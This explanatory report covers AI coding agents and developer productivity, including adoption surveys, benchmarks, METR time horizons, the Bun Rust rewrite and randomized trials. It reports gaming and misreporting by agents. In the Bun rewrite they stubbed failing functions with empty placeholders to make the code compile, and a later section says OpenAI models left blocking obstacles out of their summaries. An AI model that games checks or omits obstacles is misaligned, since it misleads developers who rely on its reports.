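# AI Coding Agents and Developer Productivity: What the Evidence Shows

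## How AI coding tools work and how software gets made

AI coding agents are programs that write, run and revise software. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them and tests the result. Agents are the most recent kind of coding assistant, a term that covers any AI tool that helps write software, including those that only suggest the next line. All these assistants run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

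Many people who build, sell or study AI call coding agents one of its most valuable current uses. The claim is plausible, since the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, call software "by far the most advanced application of generative AI to date". But an advanced application isn't necessarily a valuable one, and the evidence for value is usually a claim about productivity, which can mean different things. It can mean that a developer finishes a task in half the time, that a developer writes twice as much code, or that a company earns more from its software than it spends on AI. One of these can happen without the others. Code that took an hour to write may wait a week for review, and nobody may ever use it. So one headline can report that AI doubled productivity and another that it barely changed, and both can be right because they refer to different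 quantities.

### From bug report to release

Suppose a phone app for splitting restaurant bills adds the tip twice whenever someone pays in cash. A user complains, and someone on the team writes an *issue*, which is a description of the problem on a shared list where colleagues can discuss it and link to the relevant code. Many teams keep these lists on GitHub, a website that stores software projects and tracks every change to them. One developer takes on the issue.

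That developer opens a *branch*, a separate copy of the code where changes don't affect anyone else's work. Finding the cause might take most of a morning, though the fix may be only three lines long. The developer will probably write a test, a short program that splits a sample bill and checks the total. When the fix works, the developer saves it as a *commit*, a bundle of related changes with a short description, which the team can later undo all at once.

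The next step is a *pull request* (PR), a proposal to bring the branch into the main code. In the *code review* that follows, a colleague, or in some teams a program, checks the change and may request revisions. Once the reviewer approves the change, someone *merges* the pull request, which makes the fix part of the main code. Diners still see the wrong tip until the team packages the code as a *release*, with a version number and a list of changes, and makes it available to them.

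Demirer and colleagues treat this process as a ladder: lines of code make up files, files make up commits, commits make up pull requests, pull requests make up projects, and projects lead to releases. At each rung, people have to do a different kind of work, such as judging whether a fix is correct or whether the app is ready to release. A tool that speeds up typing affects only the bottom rung, which is one reason gains shrink on the way to release.

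### Three generations of tools

The tools differ most usefully in what they leave for the person to do.

*Autocomplete* came first. In June 2022 GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted coding assistant built on a large language model. As the developer types code, or a plain-language comment about what the code should do, Copilot proposes lines that might follow, which the developer accepts or ignores. To fix the tip bug with autocomplete, the developer still has to find the cause, open the right file and put the cursor in the right place. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers began pasting code into it and pasting answers back. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a code editor designed around AI, built chat into the editor itself.

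*Supervised agents* began to spread in early 2025. A developer can type "the tip counts twice on cash payments, fix it" and watch the agent look through the project, change several files and run the tests. The developer approves or rejects the edits, corrects the agent when it goes wrong, and remains responsible for what goes into the main code. Some agents, such as Cursor and Copilot, run in an editor. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take instructions at a command line or in a separate window. Research papers often call supervised agents "sync" agents.

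*Background agents*, or "async" agents, work without the developer watching. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that developers can assign an issue to, as they would to a colleague. The agent runs on a cloud machine, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts its commits in a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification, reviews the change, and asks for revisions or merges it.

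| Step in the bug fix | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Background agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem | Person | Person | Person |
| Find the cause | Person | Agent, with the person watching | Agent |
| Write the fix | Person, with suggestions | Agent, with the person watching | Agent |
| Run the tests | Person | Agent, with the person watching | Agent |
| Make the commit and pull request | Person | Person, with some help | Agent |
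| Review and merge | Person | Person | Person |
| Release | Person | Person | Person |

The table's categories are less distinct in practice. Claude Code and Codex can work in either mode, and the same developer may supervise the tool closely on a delicate change and then let it work alone on a dull one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the line between supervised and background use depends more on the task and the amount of supervision than on the technology. It is therefore safer to read the labels as describing how somebody used a tool rather than which tool they used.

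### The loop inside an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. What makes it an agent is a surrounding program, the *harness*, that turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, describe the cycle, which goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, together with a list of tools available to it, such as searching files, editing them or running commands.
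2. The model produces a reply. It contains either a request to use a tool, in a fixed format that the harness can recognise, or a statement that the task is complete.
3. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool. For sensitive actions it can first stop and wait for the developer's permission.
4. The harness adds the result to the record of everything so far and sends the longer record back to the model.

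For the tip bug, the agent might use the first few rounds to search for the word "tip" and open the file that calculates totals. It edits the calculation in a later round and runs the tests in another. If a test fails, the error message goes into the record, and the model's next reply can contain a different edit. The rounds continue until the model's output marks the job as done.

The loop ends when the model produces a statement that the work is complete, whether or not it is. Much of the feedback in the loop comes from tests, so an agent working on a project with few tests has little to correct it. For example, the code might calculate the tip correctly for cash but not for cards, and nothing in the loop would reveal the error.

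The loop also makes agents more expensive to run than autocomplete. The harness calls the model many times for one task, and the record it sends grows with each round, often to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Users pay for those tokens, either directly or through a subscription with limits, and the amount they pay is called the token spend.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than a large project contains, so the agent has to search for the relevant parts. Developers shorten the search by adding guidance files to the project, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that explain things such as how to run the tests, how the code is organised and which conventions the team follows. The harness loads these files automatically.

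Moving from supervised to background use can be largely a matter of changing permissions. A cautious developer approves each command, while one who trusts the agent, or has confined it to an isolated environment with plenty of tests, sets the harness to accept every command automatically.

### How many developers use them

Use of AI coding tools has grown quickly, although estimates vary by source. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its annual survey since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using them at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The latest round, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents do so daily,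 and that 66% of AI users work with coding agents. They mostly use AI to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

Extending the earlier series to 2026 is risky. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Until 2025, the survey question was about AI tools in the "development process", but in 2026 it was about AI tools or agents at work and included a list of kinds to tick.

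Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April 2026, asked specifically about agents. It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves. The share using no AI-assisted technology at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. Some people may have stopped using AI, but it seems more likely that the two surveys reached different mixes of people, which would make the measured rise in agent use imprecise too.

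JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, got much higher figures from a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. *AI Coding Agents* (Bogdanov) reports that 90% used coding agents at least weekly between May and July 2026, including 68% who used them daily. About 23% of developers in the survey still write most of their code by hand, and agents generate only around a tenth of that group's code (JetBrains, 2026).

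Coding agents often leave traces in GitHub projects, such as guidance files or a line in a commit naming the agent as co-author, so researchers can estimate adoption without relying on developers' memory. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects for these traces and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted coding agents as of 21 February 2026. Adoption was higher among younger projects, but large and mature ones adopted agents about as often as small ones. The estimate can be too low because users can switch the traces off, or too high because someone may add a guidance file for an agent that writes little or no code. It doesn't contradict the surveys, which count people rather than projects, because a developer who uses an agent every day may also contribute to several projects that show no sign of it.

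### What a productivity gain can mean

Heavy use shows that developers find the tools worth opening. Whether they get more done is a separate matter, and "more done" can mean at least seven things. For the tip bug:

- Task completed: does the agent fix the bug at all?
- Time saved: how much sooner does the developer have a working fix than without the tool?
- Gain felt: how much faster does the developer think the work went?
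- Output: how many commits or pull requests does the developer produce in a month? Pull requests per developer in a given time are a common measure of throughput.
- Quality: does the fix work without breaking something else, and can the next developer easily understand and change it? That ease is the code's maintainability.
- Software shipped: does the fix reach users in a release, and do releases come more often?
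- Value net of cost: what is the fix worth, after subtracting subscriptions, token spend and the hours people put into supervising and reviewing?

A developer can easily gain on one of these and lose on another. Suppose an agent repairs the tip calculation in ten minutes by copying it into a second file and correcting the copy. The task is complete, the developer has saved time, and the commit count has gone up by one. But the next person to change how tips work has to find both calculations and may miss one.

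Researchers have not settled on a short list of productivity measures. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five, so even a careful study may cover only a small part of the subject, and two careful studies may have few measures in common.

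Even measures with the same name can differ. Time was the most common category in the review, but some papers timed tasks directly, some asked developers to rate whether they had worked faster, and others relied on interviews. They reported results in seconds, hours, percentages or points on an agreement scale. The time until a colleague approves a pull request also differs from the time until somebody merges it, because an approved change can wait for days before it is merged. On a questionnaire, a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean that their productivity stayed the same or that it fell.

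Wittig and colleagues conclude that even closely related findings can usually be compared only by direction (better or worse), not by size. They also found that perceived gains look better than measured ones. A report that AI raised productivity by 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was measured.

### How researchers look for an effect

A developer can fix a particular bug for the first time only once, either with AI or without it. Every study therefore has to estimate what would have happened in the other case, and the common study designs can get that estimate wrong in different ways.

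In a *randomized trial*, researchers randomly choose which people get the AI tool, or which tasks allow it. With enough people or tasks, this spreads skill, motivation and difficulty roughly evenly between the two groups, so any remaining difference probably comes from the tool. That makes it the best design for showing cause. Its main weakness is that the results apply to the tasks, people and tools in the trial, and may not carry over to ordinary work. Trials of coding assistants have used tasks ranging from short exercises written by researchers to real issues in real projects. A trial also needs volunteers who are willing to work without AI when assigned to, and they become harder to find as people come to depend on it. If the keenest users stay away, the result suffers from selection bias, meaning that the people in the study differ from those outside it.

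A *difference-in-differences* study compares the change among people who adopted a tool with the change among people who didn't, without assigning the tool at random. Say adopters went from 10 pull requests a month to 15, while non-adopters went from 10 to 12. The non-adopters' rise of 2 is an estimate of how much adopters would have risen without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is (15 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 3 extra pull requests a month. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If ambitious developers on growing projects adopt first, their extra growth will look like an effect of AI.

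Demirer and colleagues took several steps to make that assumption believable. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they paired each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier whose activity had been similar over the previous 12 weeks. They used the earlier year because by the time of adoption, many apparent non-adopters could have been using AI privately. They then checked that the two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI as a placebo test. A large effect there would have suggested that the method was picking up something other than AI. These checks help a good deal, but if something besides AI made developers busier in the later year, part of that growth could still end up in the estimate.

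A *within-person comparison* measures the same developers before and after they got the tool, or on tasks with and without it, so lasting differences between people, such as talent, don't affect the result. The main risk is timing. A developer may well install an agent at the start of a big project, when the number of commits was about to rise anyway, or gain experience over the same months and attribute the improvement to the tool. Choice of task also distorts the comparison, because the agent will look fast if developers give it the easy bugs and keep the hard ones. Researchers can remove this second problem by randomly choosing which of a developer's tasks allow AI, which makes the comparison a randomized trial.

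In the review by Wittig and colleagues, only 15 of the 27 papers that dealt explicitly with productivity discussed any outside factor that might have influenced their results. Together they named 44 such factors, 21 of which appeared in only one paper.

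## How much programming work agents can finish on their own

An agent has completed a task when its work meets a standard set in advance, such as passing a project's tests. Completion is the easiest thing to measure about an agent because it doesn't require a comparison with a developer working alone, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of productivity. Suppose an agent correctly fixes the double tip in the bill-splitting app, and the developer then spends an hour checking three lines that might have taken forty minutes to write by hand. An agent can also get the fix wrong but save the developer most of a morning by finding the file that causes the problem. Only trials that time people with and without AI can measure these gains and losses. How often agents complete tasks does, however, limit how much work a developer can hand over.

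### How benchmarks grade a solution

Researchers usually measure completion with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which they can compare models' scores. For a long time the standard benchmark for coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a GitHub issue that already has a human-written fix.

OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The grading program then applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the change didn't break something else.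 The model fails the task if any test fails.

Grading this way is easy and strict, and it works as long as the tests accept every correct fix and the model hasn't already seen the answer. By February 2026 OpenAI had concluded that neither condition was met, and it stopped reporting scores.

Some of the benchmark's tests were faulty despite careful screening. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older collection, and kept 500. It later audited the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for fixes the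 task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original developer fixed in the same pull request.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, so it overstates how flawed the whole benchmark was. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. That is still enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%, and the top score at the time was 80.9%.

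The models' training data also included some of the answers. AI companies train models on public code, and these projects are public. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced specific details of some problems or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix a human had written from only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a setting that the issue didn't describe and that the project introduced in a later version.

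Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, labels the benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". A high score is still decent evidence that a model can fix modest bugs in well-known Python projects, but a two-point lead over a competitor means very little.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

Better tests would fix only part of this, because maintainers care about more than whether the code works. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of work by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Their reasons were poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions. Maintainers reject some human-written changes too, so the figure doesn't measure how much worse the agents were than people. It does suggest that the share of issues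 an agent can resolve to maintainers' satisfaction is roughly half its SWE-bench score.

Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, designed a benchmark around this problem. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution should be good enough that the maintainer would merge it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, using projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The criteria include the quality of the agent's tests and whether the agent stayed within the task. An agent that fixed the tip and also rearranged the app's settings menu ought to lose marks, even if both changes worked.

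Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how an early version of the benchmark was graded. The agent gets a copy of the project and one issue, and works alone in an isolated environment. Graders then apply hidden tests and a checklist that the maintainer wrote. The checklist covers whether the code behaves correctly, breaks anything that used to work, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

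Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. The following month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. This doesn't mean that half of all agent-written pull requests are unusable, because the FrontierCode tasks are deliberately hard and the agent doesn't get the reviewer comments that would give it a second try in an ordinary project. A checklist can also be as wrong as a test, and it reflects the taste of whoever wrote it.

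### Time horizons

A score of 49.1% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. It times skilled people as they attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs models on the same tasks. The main figure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. METR also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter because models are more reliable on short tasks.

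Going from a pile of successes and failures to one number takes a curve. If *t* is the time a person needs, the standard method assumes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* × log₂ *t*)))

where *a* is higher for more capable models and *b* is higher for models whose success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer. The chance of success is exactly one half when *a* = *b* × log₂ *t*, so the 50% horizon is *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*). In this formula, every doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

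A 12-hour horizon therefore means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. The agent itself may need far less time. A 50% success rate is poor for anyone who can't easily tell whether the agent succeeded.

Horizons have grown very fast. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released after the prediction, was already around 12 hours. METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing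 the news site The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| Model | Year | Approximate time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours | Cotra |
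| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | A work week | Faisal |

Over the long run the horizon doubled about every seven months. Faisal puts the recent pace at 3.6 months.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and that METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of the longest ones. METR has since added tasks that it expects to take people far longer. This helps with the first problem but probably not with the second, because hiring experts to spend weeks on a test task is expensive.

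ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation to see how much the human times matter. The original method treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact and ignores those who tried and failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, since an error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

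The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked. The growth since then is harder to discount, because outside that range Fithian found the relationship close to what METR had assumed.

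### Work that a program can't check

The more serious doubt is whether horizons carry over to ordinary work. Success on METR's original tasks could be checked automatically. AI companies also train models by rewarding them when a program confirms that their answer is right, so models probably do best on this sort of task.

METR's November update includes some tasks where a person has to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On the design task, though, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier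 were clearly below it. Neither task is programming in the narrow sense, but a large part of a senior developer's job is making decisions that no test suite can settle, such as what to build or which of two designs will cause less trouble in a year.

AI companies have begun to publish internal figures, and these are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with horizons estimated from benchmark scores, using an 80% success rate for both. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model in early September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios put the internal horizons at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

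Those ratios are too uncertain to rely on. Naam converted scores from Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities into hours, rather than using horizons METR had measured for these models. The internal tasks were mostly research work rather than everyday programming. Real requests also include some that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Still, other evidence supports the direction of the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, not only coding, and that none of them met the standard it expects of an employee. It would be a mistake to give an agent a vague week-long project because it has a week-long time horizon, though the horizon would be a much better guide if the project came with a thorough set of tests.

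### Three very large projects

Developers have given agents jobs much larger than a week's work, and some of these succeeded. The best documented is the conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had a long history of crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator (Sumner, 2026), describes how agents converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer in charge and up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

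Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Claude then translated three files as a trial before moving on to the rest of the 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one Claude instance wrote it, two others received only the finished change and instructions to find faults in it, and another corrected it. At first none of the code worked, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through the errors and then the failing tests until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

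Sumner mostly worked on repairing the process. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's work with commands that reset the shared files. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions rather than the code.

At list prices, the AI cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one and introduced 19 that the team knows of, all since repaired. One of the 19 came from a line that looks almost identical in both languages. The line performs a necessary step inside a safety check, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version users receive, so the code worked on developers' machines and failed for some users. A test suite with more than a million checks hadn't caught the bug.

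The eleven days also ended when the code was merged, before its full release. When Sumner wrote about the project on 8 July, the new Bun had been through 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge, and ordinary users could get it only as a preview. Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on it since June.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports a similar project at GitHub, which rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that doing it the old way would have taken a whole team a year or two.

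The third project produced proofs. In *formal verification*, a developer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and another program checks every step. This gives much stronger assurance than tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of, but it has been too slow for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found in them. These properties are narrower than overall security. One proof, for instance, shows that a library's single-threaded test programs, when built for a certain type of chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set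 size.

These projects show that agents can finish enormous jobs under the right conditions. They are much weaker evidence about how much time agents save, because none has a control group and the time humans would have taken is a guess. For Bun, that guess may not be the relevant number, since Sumner admits that the team would never have spent a year on a rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The AI made the rewrite worth doing rather than replacing three years of engineers' labour, and that might be more or less valuable than saving the labour.

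Successful projects are also more likely to be reported, since a team that spent $100,000 on a rewrite and then threw it away has little reason to write a blog post. The people reporting these projects have a stake in them too. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used one of Anthropic's unreleased models. GitHub sells the product it rebuilt.

All three jobs also had an unusually clear definition of success. Bun's tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so the team could run the same suite on the old and new versions. GitHub had a working program to copy, and a proof can be verified with a checker. A developer who asks for a new feature usually has no such test or model, because the old program doesn't have the feature and nobody has yet decided exactly what it should do.

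### When an agent's report leaves things out

Benchmarks check an agent's work with tests, but on the job, developers often start from the agent's own summary, which can be incomplete. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked part of the work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

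In the bill-splitting app, for example, an agent might fail to find the file of sample card payments, test its fix only on cash, and report that the tip is now correct without mentioning the missing file. The report is true for the cash payments the agent tested. A developer who knew about the missing file would find it in five minutes, but one who didn't would have to repeat the agent's checks to discover the gap. Such omissions matter most with background agents, because nobody is watching when they run into an obstacle.

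## Time saved on a task in controlled trials

Researchers use randomized trials to measure whether handing a bug to an agent and checking its fix takes less time than writing the fix by hand. In one of the best-known trials, AI cut the time for a task by more than half, but in another it made tasks take about a fifth longer.

Researchers also make the results harder to compare by writing "50% faster" when they mean that a task took 50% less time. A task that drops from 100 minutes to 50 does take 50% less time, but the developer is working twice as fast, which is 100% faster. If *s* is the share of time saved, then

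speed with AI ÷ speed without AI = 1 / (1 − *s*)

Saving 55.8% of the time therefore means working at 1 / 0.442 = 2.26 times the old speed, and saving 21% means working at 1 / 0.79 = 1.27 times the old speed. When a task takes 19% longer, *s* is −0.19 and the developer works at 1 / 1.19 = 0.84 times the old speed. These percentages are the main results of the three most-cited trials.

### Two early trials with set tasks

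In May and June 2022, just before GitHub opened Copilot to everyone, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write the same small JavaScript program (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). The program was a toy HTTP server that takes a request for a file and returns either the file or an error code. Everyone started from a skeleton and could see the 12 tests the program had to pass. Each participant was timed from when their copy of the project was ready until they had a version that passed all 12. Participants earned $160 for finishing within half an hour but only $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

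The trial randomly assigned 45 programmers to use Copilot and 50 to work without it, though the second group could still search the web as usual. Among those who finished, the Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the other group 161, a saving of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but its estimate of how much is imprecise. All four people who took over 300 minutes were working without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

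Only 35 people in each group completed both the task and the survey, so the averages leave out 10 people from the Copilot group and 15 from the other. If the people who gave up were mostly slow, the group without Copilot looks faster than it was, and the true saving is larger. Five people in the Copilot group also started without the tool because they never finished signing up for it, which would again make the measured saving too small. However, three of the four researchers worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, and the team didn't measure code quality beyond the 12 tests.

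In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a harder task in the summer of 2024: adding a service that logs messages from a made-up product. The engineers started from ten files of unfamiliar code, 474 lines in all, and had to edit them, update the tests and get everything to pass. Half used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a box for describing a change in plain language. Dropouts are much less of a worry here because 93 of the 96 engineers finished.

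The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. The usually quoted figure of 21% comes from a statistical model that uses the logarithm of time, so that a few very slow sessions don't dominate, and adjusts for differences between the groups. By chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and engineers who coded that much took 32% less time on the task with or without AI. When the model didn't adjust for differences between developers, it estimated that AI saved 26% of the time.

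With the adjustment, the 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. AI probably saved these engineers time, but the trial doesn't rule out that it made no difference. Paradis and colleagues also acknowledge that they evaluated their own company's tools.

The Google paper suggests that its saving was smaller than Peng's mainly because Google engineers differ from freelancers. That may be right, but the tasks differed at least as much as the people did. The real difference in savings may also be small, since both confidence intervals include savings from 21% to 40%.

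### METR's trial on real issues

Both trials used self-contained exercises on code the participants hadn't written. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected that a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. For METR, they ran a trial in which developers did their own work on their own projects.

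The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects that averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. On average, each developer had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on, split up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they made these forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each issue.

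On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes as a chat assistant and sometimes as a supervised agent. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete. They submitted each fix as a pull request, made the changes reviewers asked for, and reported how long they worked before and after the review.

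In company experiments that count output, a developer with AI might split one change into three pull requests and appear three times as productive. Listing the tasks before randomly assigning them to be done with or without AI protects the result from this problem, because an issue already on the list is more or less the same piece of work either way.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A plain comparison of average times gives 34% longer, but that is unfair to AI, because the coin flips happened to assign it slightly harder tasks. The researchers corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts, using the model

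log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time the task took, AI is 1 for AI-allowed tasks and 0 for the rest, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. For two tasks with the same forecast, exp(β) is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without. It came out at 1.19. Since the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, the flip couldn't have influenced them.

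The researchers also labelled screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they also had to write prompts, and they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They were idle a little more often too.

### Why AI might have slowed these developers down

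Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn that the trial was too small to test any of them properly, so these explanations are closer to informed speculation than to findings.

Most of the five relate to how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experts and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Some found it very useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. In the bill-splitting app, a newcomer might need a morning to find the faulty line in the tip calculation, and AI can shorten that search. The person who wrote the calculation can go straight to the line, so AI saves them no search time.

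The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing everything and writing the fix by hand. The tools seem to have been less reliable on large projects, partly because those projects depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer described a line that had to stay in the code to handle an unusual case involving older versions, but the model had no way to get that information.

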